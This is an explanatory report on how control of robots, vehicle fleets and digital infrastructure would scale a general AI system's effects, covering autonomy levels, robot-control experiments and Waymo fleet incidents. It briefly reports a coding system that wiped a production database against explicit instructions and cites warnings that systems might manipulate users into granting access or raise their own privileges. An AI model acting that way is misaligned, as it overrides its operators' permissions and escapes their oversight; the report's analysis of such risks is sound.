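# How Far Control of Machines and Digital Infrastructure Would Scale a General AI System's Effects

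## What control of machines and infrastructure means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system controls a machine when its output reaches the machine as a command and the machine carries the command out. A chatbot's answer changes little outside the screen until somebody reads it and acts on it. If the same program is connected to a car, a water pump or a company's servers, its output takes effect without a reader. One program can also command a great many machines in different places at the same moment. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes the world's robots as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. People disagree about how much that combination would change, with some expecting it to alter the course of history. Much of the disagreement is about what "control" covers, so this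 section defines the terms first.

### General AI systems, actuators and access

A *general AI system* can perform many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not build it for. Official documents mostly call this "general-purpose AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for models and systems that perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), requires a model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A program that only forecasts a building's demand for heat does not meet that definition, however good its forecasts. The definition is less demanding than that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vermeer and colleagues define as AI that can perform any intellectual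 task a human can. Today's leading chatbots are general AI systems, whether or not people call them AGI.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. The added components matter here because a model alone only produces output, and something else has to carry that output to a machine.

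The last link in that chain is an *actuator*, the part that turns a command into a physical change, such as a motor, valve, brake or switch. (Sensors do the opposite, turning the state of the world into data.) Some commands matter a lot without reaching an actuator, such as a command to a payment system that empties an account. *Digital infrastructure* means the computer systems that run shared services such as power, water, payments, communications and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). The law sometimes uses the term more narrowly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an EU cybersecurity directive that lists digital infrastructure as one critical sector alongside energy, transport, banking and drinking water.

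*Access* is what a system is technically able to command, and it is separate from intelligence. A thermostat with almost no intelligence can run a boiler, which a model that can prove theorems cannot do without a connection to it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the effect a single model can have varies enormously with the tools and setting people give it.

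A paper by Apollo Research draws a finer distinction between a system's *capabilities* (what it can do under ideal conditions), its *affordances* (what its surroundings let it reach) and its *permissions* (what its developers authorise it to do). A system might be able to open a social media site and read the posts without having permission to publish, and permission to publish would be useless if it had no connection to the site.

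Permissions limit access only where something enforces them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes a coding system that wiped an entire production database (the live data behind a running service). Its instructions explicitly forbade any changes, but it still had the access to make them.

Access and intelligence are also not fully independent. The same paper warns that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, and that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could raise its own privileges. A list of what a system can control today is therefore a starting point, and it is less likely to stay accurate the more capable the system is.

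### Three levels of authority

A system with access to a machine may or may not need a person's approval for its commands. Engineers have graded this degree of independence for decades. Researchers who study how people work with machines had a ten-level scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, for operating undersea equipment remotely, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the car industry's current levels of driving automation back to it. Three levels are enough for most purposes: the system advises a person, acts after a person approves, or acts alone.

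Take the heating of an office building on a night when frost is coming.

- **Advising.** The AI system compares the indoor temperatures with the forecast and sends the caretaker a message recommending that the boiler start at five instead of six. The caretaker gets up and changes the timer, or goes back to sleep.
- **Acting after approval.** The system prepares the new schedule itself, and the message comes with a button. The boiler starts early only if the caretaker presses it.
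- **Acting alone.** The system sends the schedule to the boiler's controller at midnight. The caretaker finds a line about it in the log next morning, if anyone looks at the log.

The model could be identical in all three cases. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A developer can require a very capable system to ask before each step, or let a much weaker one run unattended if the job is simple enough.

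The heating example shows that the gaps between the levels differ in kind. An adviser needs no connection to the boiler. A system that waits for approval needs the same connection as one that acts alone, and differs only in that the caretaker must press a button before it acts. If the caretaker starts pressing the button without reading the proposals, the system is effectively acting alone. Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping. Their version of the approval level is also looser than the one above, since the system asks only when it gets stuck or when an action is consequential. One system can therefore hold several levels of authority at once, free to change a room's temperature by half a degree but required to ask before it shuts down the boiler. It may be hard, however, to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

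Buildings also suggest how far practice lags behind what is possible. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It distinguishes low-stakes decisions, such as setting comfort temperatures, from high-stakes ones, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, and found no study that let a language model make high-stakes decisions alone. In one real office, a language model issued the temperature settings over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, and the experimenters reported energy savings of 47.9 per cent, a large figure from a single office. None of the 66 studies reported sustained operation. One obstacle is that the systems took seconds to minutes per decision, which is too slow for the fastest control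 loops, such as those that move air dampers.

### Direct and indirect control

An AI system has *direct* control of a machine or computer service when it issues the commands that the machine or service carries out. It has *indirect* control when it persuades, pays or instructs people to operate the machine or service. For example, a system that opens a valve itself has direct control of the valve, while one that emails a technician a convincing work order to open it has indirect control, as long as the technician complies.

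At the advising level, a system can have only indirect control. The other two levels allow direct control, though a system that acts alone may still use people, for instance by hiring someone to do what no connected machine can. Control is still direct when a person must approve a command, because the system issues the command and the person only allows or blocks it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw much the same line. They call an environment "mediated" if an AI system can affect the real world only through human intermediaries, and "physical" if it can handle tangible objects without them. They then rate systems from 0 to 5 by combining the environment with the strength of the system's influence. For any given strength above mere observation, moving from a mediated to a physical environment adds one point. A tightly constrained system that handles physical objects therefore scores 3, the same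 as a system of middling influence that works through people. The scores are judgements, which they offer as a rough guide that needs refining, but they imply that a system working through people can outrank one that handles objects directly if its influence is strong enough.

Their scheme has no obvious place for the program that deletes a database, because no person stands between the command and the result and no tangible object moves. The same is true of one of their own examples, an AI financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars where another could only recommend them. Both are direct control under the definition used here, because no person had to agree to carry out the action.

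A person who carries out an AI system's instructions takes time, may refuse, and may notice that an instruction is absurd. A motor acts without this delay or scrutiny unless an engineer has built in a check. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that software without a body can also hurt people through misread goals or bad behaviour, but not directly in the physical world, whereas a robot can hit, cut or run over someone. People are an imperfect safeguard because they get tired and can be fooled or bribed.

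### Six measures of scale

A system could have direct control of a smart lamp or a power station, so knowing that it has direct control is not enough to judge how large its effects could be. This report therefore uses six measures of scale. They are a checklist written for this report rather than a formula from the literature, and there is no justification for multiplying or adding them to get a score.

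The *number of machines* is how many one system can command. *What each can do* has to be considered alongside the number, since a hundred lorries matter more than a hundred thousand lamps. Vermeer and colleagues give most weight to robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and onboard computing power. *Speed* is the time from command to effect, and most importantly whether that is long enough for a person to intervene.

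*Shared failure* refers to whether one fault can stop or misdirect many machines at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Machines that run the same software have the same weaknesses, and Vermeer and colleagues raise the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under hostile control. *Spread* refers to whether the problem extends beyond the machines that failed. In a cascade, each part that fails overloads or disables others. *Time to recover* is the time from the failure until the service works again.

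Parts of the list appear in earlier work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility to their own ratings. Apollo Research grades scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

The checklist covers two systems that send cars the wrong way: a chatbot that gives a single driver bad directions, and an AI system that makes a mistake while steering every car in a city.

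| Measure | Chatbot misdirects one driver | One system steers every car in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | One, and the driver still steers it | All of them |
| What each can do | Whatever a car can do, if the driver agrees | Whatever a car can do |
| Speed | Slow enough for the driver to read, doubt and turn back | A fraction of a second from command to wheels |
| Shared failure | None; other drivers have their own directions | One bad update or map error can reach every car together |
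| Spread | A late arrival | Ambulances, buses and deliveries stuck behind stopped cars |
| Time to recover | Until the next junction | Until engineers find the fault and somebody clears the roads |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because a popular chatbot also advises many drivers. If it sent them all towards the same closed bridge, the number of machines and the shared failure would start to resemble the right-hand column, though each driver could still see the barrier and brake. Conversely, if every car in the city had an emergency brake that worked independently of the central system, the worst outcomes would be much less likely, even with the same number of cars. Fleet size alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger, much of which depends on whether anything between the command and the wheels can override the command.

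### Where things stand in late 2026

AI already controls a fair amount of machinery, but specialised software still runs much of the machinery that is heavy or fast. Waymo's self-driving cars, of which there are about 4,000 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), run on a system built for driving, and armed forces have deployed AI-controlled drones. In buildings, Neubauer and colleagues found that purpose-built control methods remain more widely adopted than language models for fast control. Many industrial robots contain no general AI. General models for robots exist, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Nvidia's GR00T N1, but in 2025 Perlo and colleagues judged that developers were only slowly pairing such models with hardware good enough to use them. General models have advanced furthest where commands are easy to send and the machine is small or consists of software.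 Agents such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent operate computers directly. In the home, Google has been replacing its older voice assistant on speakers and displays with Gemini, its general model, since October 2025, and CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* (2026) reports an update to make it process complex household commands faster. The programming interfaces that Google is combining with Gemini reach hundreds of millions of devices, according to Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home*, but that figure counts the devices outside developers can connect to, and Gemini may command far fewer on a given day.

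## How a general AI system moves a robot

Access to a robot is useful to an AI system only if the system can work out which commands to send, and even a simple job takes a great many. A request in ordinary language has to become a stream of settings for each motor, and those settings have to change whenever an object slips or a person steps in the way. Roboticists describe this process as a loop of sensing, planning, acting and checking. General AI systems are much better at some parts of the loop than others, so what they can do with a robot depends heavily on which parts other software handles.

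### From an instruction to a movement

In July 2026 Google DeepMind showed its models controlling Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik. The instruction was "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin.

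The loop starts with cameras, sensors that report the angle of each joint, and, on some robots, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or force sensors in the gripper. For longer jobs, Google uses two models. A planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, uses the view of the room to break the request into steps. It passes each step to a second model, which turns the words and the current camera picture into movements. Ordinary motor controllers then drive each joint to its target.

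While the robot moves, the planning model uses video to judge how much of the current step is complete. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model did this only moderately well, picking the correct one of five progress bands 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for random guessing. It was better at identifying when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is still long enough to overfill a cup. If the model detects that a step has failed, it can have the robot retry that step without restarting the whole job.

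A general AI system steering a robot can correct only the mistakes it notices. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from the AI company Anthropic, steer a real robot dog through an office with a mark drawn at the centre of its camera image. In one corridor, the model noted that the hallway was drifting to the left of the mark, concluded that the dog was facing too far right, and turned it back. In another run, it recognised a small bin, wrongly judged that the bin was out of the way, and walked the dog into it. The dog caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the dog.

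### Three ways into the loop

A general model can write the program that controls the robot, choose among skills the robot already has, or produce the motor commands itself.

Of the ways a model can control a robot, writing a program requires the least speed from the model. The model can take minutes to write the program, which then runs the control loop without the model and reacts as fast as the robot's computer allows. In experiments by Berman and colleagues, programs written by the best models kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, the length of the test. A person can also read the code before running it. But the program handles only situations the model anticipated, unless the model later revises it. The approach is spreading. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an article from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes AI agents that write robot code as a main theme of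 November's Conference on Robot Learning.

When the model chooses among skills, it issues commands such as "go to this point on the map" or "walk forward at this speed", and separate software handles balance and footing. A decision every few seconds is often enough, though a robot near people needs a faster response. Berman and colleagues tested this arrangement on eleven navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The models struggled most with keeping track of where the robot was. Telling them which way it faced, in degrees, improved performance in every configuration.

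Motor commands are the hardest output to produce, most obviously because they must come so fast. By the same team's estimate, a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright. General models answering without extended reasoning produced one every two and a half to five seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while each model computed its answer, but even then no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. With a simulated arm, which cannot fall over, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Slowness cannot explain that result, but the models also misjudged distances from pictures, and a bad grasp early on could ruin every later step. When the researchers added a pointer that reported the object and distance at a chosen spot, Mythos Preview's success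 on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

*Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) are built to turn camera pictures and an instruction directly into robot movements. One VLA, π0.7 from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, joins a language model of four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to an 860-million-parameter part that generates the motion, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. As the tutorial *From π0 to π0.7* explains, a robot arm has to keep moving smoothly while new pictures arrive and objects slip. Models of π0.7's size answer faster than the largest chatbots, and many VLAs also produce a short batch of movements at a time, so that the arm can carry out one batch while the model computes the next.

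A general model can also supervise a VLA, accepting, editing or replacing each movement it proposes. Berman and colleagues found that on familiar tasks, every pairing of a general model with a VLA did worse than the VLA alone. Mythos Preview overrode sound proposals too often. But on three new tasks that the VLA never completed by itself, the strongest general models completed some attempts. Supervision seems to help mainly when the VLA can't handle a task alone, and the supervisor has to recognise when that is the case.

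### Project Fetch

Anthropic tested the code-writing route on a real robot dog, first with people doing the work and later with a model doing nearly all of it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first phase, which took place in August 2025 and measured how much AI helped beginners. The company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet and each other. Each team had one day to get its dog to fetch a beach ball. They began with the manufacturer's handheld controller, moved on to steering the dog with their own program, and finally tried to write a program that would find and fetch the ball unaided.

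The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the team without it finished six. On the tasks both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. The biggest difference was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do it, some of the online advice is wrong, and the team without Claude abandoned the easiest method too early. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once connected, the team without Claude was quicker at writing a steering program and at plotting the robot's position. However, its operators had to steer by occasional still pictures, while the Claude team had streaming video.

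The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. By evening, the Claude team's dog could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but neither team had a program that could bring the ball back.

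Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks in the second phase in three trials with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the opening prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task, so the model did not act alone. The researchers left out the handheld controller, which Claude could not hold, and did not time anyone driving the dog with Claude's program.

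| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Before the first phase, the researchers checked whether the older Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. It got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

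Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its programs lined the robot dog up behind the ball but controlled the pushes too poorly to bring the ball back. People using the handheld controller had managed it after some practice, by watching where each nudge sent the ball and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware did not cause Opus 4.7's failure.

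The times support only limited conclusions. Each human team made one attempt, its members were new to robots, and they spent hours getting connected. An experienced roboticist would have done much better. The tasks also required no low-level control of the robot dog's legs. But the speed with which Opus 4.7 connected to the robot matters for access, because many machines have no ready-made link to an AI system, and the tedious work of setting one up has been a modest barrier to controlling them. For this robot, the time needed fell from hours to minutes in less than a year.

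### Household errands and indoor flights

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the testing company Andon Labs, was designed so that low-level control hardly mattered. General models directed a small wheeled robot with no arms by choosing from a set of simple skills: drive, turn, take a picture, go to a point on the map, dock, and send a message. The task of delivering butter had six parts, such as working out which package needed refrigeration and planning a route in stretches of at most four metres. Each model attempted each part five times.

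The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 37 and GPT-5 at 30, though there were too few attempts for these differences to mean much. Three people who steered the robot through a web page with the same tools averaged 95 per cent. No model ever detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved. Models also rarely waited for confirmation that somebody had taken the butter, and in one run Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. A Gemini version that Google had trained specially for robots scored 27 per cent, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one unplanned episode, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and drove it over the edge.

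Andon Labs followed this in 2026 with Drone-Bench, which Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* describes. The task is to fly a small drone through an office, find a particular person from a photograph and follow them. Models write software for five parts of the task, and pass a part if their software performs as well as software that Andon Labs' staff wrote with help from coding agents. Claude Fable 5 did best of fifteen models, passing four parts in its best runs and three on average. The part it failed was building a three-dimensional model of the office from video, where it reached about 47 per cent of the pass mark.

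In the real flight, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the Andon Labs version did, but errors in its model of the office led to navigation errors, and it flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. The test covered only one office, at low speed.

Berman and colleagues got a similar result on the ground when they asked several models to take the robot dog once around a circuit of office corridors. Every model failed, usually by missing a turning or losing track of whether the dog had already turned. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small open models navigate well when they issue a drone's commands directly, but often break the required command format or fail to end the task properly.

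### Robot models in 2026

Handling objects is harder for robots than moving around. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' abilities task by task for the research organisation Epoch AI in February. Robots that navigate were already delivering food and moving goods commercially. Robots that handle objects mostly worked in warehouses and other places that people could arrange around them. They were typically three to ten times slower than a person, though being able to work twenty hours a day partly makes up for this. Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle to be transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining.

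Two months later a robot model made some progress on that. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes asking a robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company then used those spoken instructions to train a planner that could supply them automatically. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The model also folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were using those arms for the first time.

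Google has had similar results with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada reports that a version small enough to run on the robot itself can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The full model can tie knots and seal a zip-top bag with a five-fingered hand. These are demonstrations, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster. Google has since released a successor, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

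General models then overtook models built for robot control. Playground, a company that ranks robot models, placed large language models first and second in November (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). It credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with much of the recent acceleration. Playground measures capability by a model's odds of beating π0, Physical Intelligence's model from 2024. The leading model's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the preceding year. Odds can rise much faster than success rates, so the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time is easier to interpret. That share rose from 25 to 43 per cent in the same three months.

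Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It projects that within a year, if the recent pace holds, the best system will complete about 90 per cent of the hardest tasks in one prominent test on physical robots. Three months of progress is a short basis for that projection. Still, the poor scores from 2025, and even those that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, are no longer a good guide to what the newest general models can do.

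### Touch and training data

Two well-known roboticists gave reasons in 2025 to expect slower progress. One was Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to warehouse carts. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that companies were training humanoids on the wrong data. Firms such as Tesla and Figure planned to teach robots manual skills from video of people at work, but video doesn't record touch. He described an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, and no robot hand has nearly as many.

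Brooks had an answer to the obvious reply, that learning from huge amounts of data had already worked for speech, images and text. In those fields, he argued, engineers had spent decades finding out how to record and transmit the signals that people need, and nobody has done this for touch. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. (His own company sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids for investment.)

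Playground measured no progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, which supported Brooks, but in the next three months the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold. Some individual results are also hard to reconcile with his argument. Brooks had cited his colleague Benjie Holson's list of challenges that any eight-year-old could manage. By December 2025 Physical Intelligence had trained a model to do several of them, including turning a key in a lock, which Holson considered especially hard without force sensing. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these challenges at about 52 per cent and found no evidence that the robot could open other locks. They also cite the battery maker CATL, which says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability.

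With vision, robots have got further than Brooks expected, though mostly one task at a time. His ten-year forecast now looks too long, but he could still be right that general, human-like dexterity needs touch.

Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, was more worried about the quantity of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. Training a robot takes video matched with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year. He doubted the usual shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulation works for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass. Online video is plentiful, but extracting precise three-dimensional hand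 movements from it is very difficult. He repeated the warning about scarce data in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

The gap has hardly closed when measured in hours. A model from the Chinese company Meituan learned from 15,060 hours of robot recordings, or about 1.7 years, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026). That leaves a gap of nearly 60,000 to one. This comparison assumes that a robot must learn everything from robot data, and the 2026 results are evidence against that assumption. π0.7 started from a language model that had already learned a great deal about objects and words, and Runway's *Praxis-1* starts from a video model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that the start-up's model can operate two-armed robots from which it has no data. Simulation is also now used for delicate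 work. Docca describes its use for aligning gears and connecting cables, although Nvidia sells the simulation tools and so has an interest in promoting them.

Goldberg proposed closing the gap by using conventional engineering to put robots to work on narrow jobs, where they could collect data as they went. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. A hundred thousand robots recording around the clock would collect 100,000 years of data in one year, though the data would be of limited use if they all did the same thing. Physical Intelligence now has customers whose robots pack online orders, and one customer reports clear gains in speed and reliability with each new model. Since October 2026, other companies have been able to join a test programme in which they upload data from their own robots, adapt Physical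 Intelligence's models and run them from the cloud.

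## What happens when one system drives a whole fleet of vehicles

A *fleet* is a set of machines that run the same software and are managed by one organisation. In a traditional taxi firm, each driver has their own habits and blind spots. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, trains one piece of driving software and installs it in every car. When its engineers teach the software to handle an awkward junction, every car can handle it after the next update, whereas a taxi driver who learns the same lesson usually doesn't pass it on. Mistakes in the software also spread to every car. Waymo's software is specialised, but lessons and mistakes would spread in the same way through a fleet run by a general AI system. Robotaxis (taxis without a driver) have now had enough mishaps to show how that can go wrong.

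### Waymo's size and crash record

In November 2026 Waymo filed two safety recalls that each covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at about three instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

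Operators of driverless cars must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo counts its own crashes from those reports. It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind to account for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries.

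Waymo made this comparison itself, though the method comes from peer-reviewed papers and the data are public. The mileage figures don't show the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it an easier standard than a sober person in a new car. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had its most recent trouble. Correcting for all this might well shrink the advantage, but with three serious crashes against 58, it could shrink a lot without disappearing.

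A bigger problem for judging a fleet is that the figures count only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stops across a junction and holds up an ambulance, the crash rate stays the same. A rate per mile is also an average, so it does not show whether failures happen one at a time or all together.

### Why an average hides a shared fault

Suppose that each of the 4,488 cars has a 1-in-10,000 chance of stalling on any given day, and that one car's stall has nothing to do with another's. The expected number of stalls is 4,488 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.45 a day. Now suppose that cars never stall separately, but that each day brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a shared fault, such as a bad map update, that stops a tenth of the fleet. A tenth of the fleet is about 449 cars, and 449 ÷ 1,000 is again about 0.45 a day. (Both probabilities are invented for the example.)

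| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average stalls per day | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average stalls per year | 164 | 164 |
| Days without a stall | 64 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Years without a stall | Practically none | 69 per cent |
| A very bad day | Five or more cars, about once in 26 years | About 449 cars, about once in 2.7 years |

A regulator who compared one year of records would probably prefer the wrong fleet, because in about seven years out of ten the fleet with the shared fault would have no stalls, while the other would have its usual 164. The fleets differ in standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily number of stalled cars strays from its average. It is about 0.7 cars for the separate faults and 14 for the shared one, but nobody could estimate the second figure from a year without stalls.

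The two fleets would also need very different preparations. One recovery crew can handle a stalled car every other day. If a crew needs 20 minutes per car, ten crews would take about 15 hours to clear 449 stalled cars, even if none of them blocked the crews' way.

Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Whether a shared defect stops every car at the same moment depends on what triggers it.

### The school-bus recall

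In mid-September 2025 Waymo finished rolling out a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had instructions to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, reports the defect in all 3,067 cars.

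This was a common-cause fault, since one change to the software misdirected every car that met the right conditions. But each car met its school buses separately, so the fault produced scattered incidents over several weeks. The first that Waymo knows of happened on 22 September. Police issued 12 citations between then and the middle of November, and nobody crashed. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and a corrected version reached every car between 5 and 17 November. No taxi firm could retrain three thousand people in twelve days. (The formal recall followed in December. In a recall like this one, the company changes the software and replaces no parts.)

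Copying a fix quickly is only useful if the fix works. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, about two months after the update. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people are not a high standard here. But the car had stopped correctly by itself, and the assistant's wrong answer led it to drive on.

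In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

### The San Francisco blackout

On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Unlike the school buses, the outage affected many cars at the same time.

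Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car would also occasionally ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer, some in the middle of junctions, added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon.

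A simple queue shows how a modest rise in requests can stop most of a fleet. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how many people were answering them, so the numbers here are invented, except for the fleet size of 800 to 1,000 cars, which comes from *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

If a fleet has 900 cars and 15 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute, the assistants can answer 15 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every two hours, so 7.5 requests arrive a minute and half the assistants are idle. In the blackout, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving, so 45 arrive a minute, three times as many as the assistants can answer. The backlog initially grows by 30 cars a minute.

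The number of waiting cars grows more slowly over time, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 300 cars are still moving, since they send 15 requests a minute (300 ÷ 20), which is as many as the assistants can answer. The other 600 are standing still, and a new request waits 40 minutes (600 ÷ 15). The number of waiting cars takes about an hour to get close to 600, but it reaches about 240 in the first ten minutes.

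By the same rough arithmetic, doubling the number of assistants would have left 300 cars waiting about ten minutes each, and halving the rate of requests would have left 300 cars waiting 20 minutes each. If only 300 cars had been on the road, no lasting backlog would have formed. That last result supports a criticism from Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He called the episode an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, though their software did not seem to have broken down.

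Real queues can have longer delays than this one. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that operators lack good ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so an assistant who answered requests in the order they arrived might release a car while the one blocking it was still waiting for help. Smith also pointed out that if the power cut had taken down the wireless networks, the assistants could not have helped at all.

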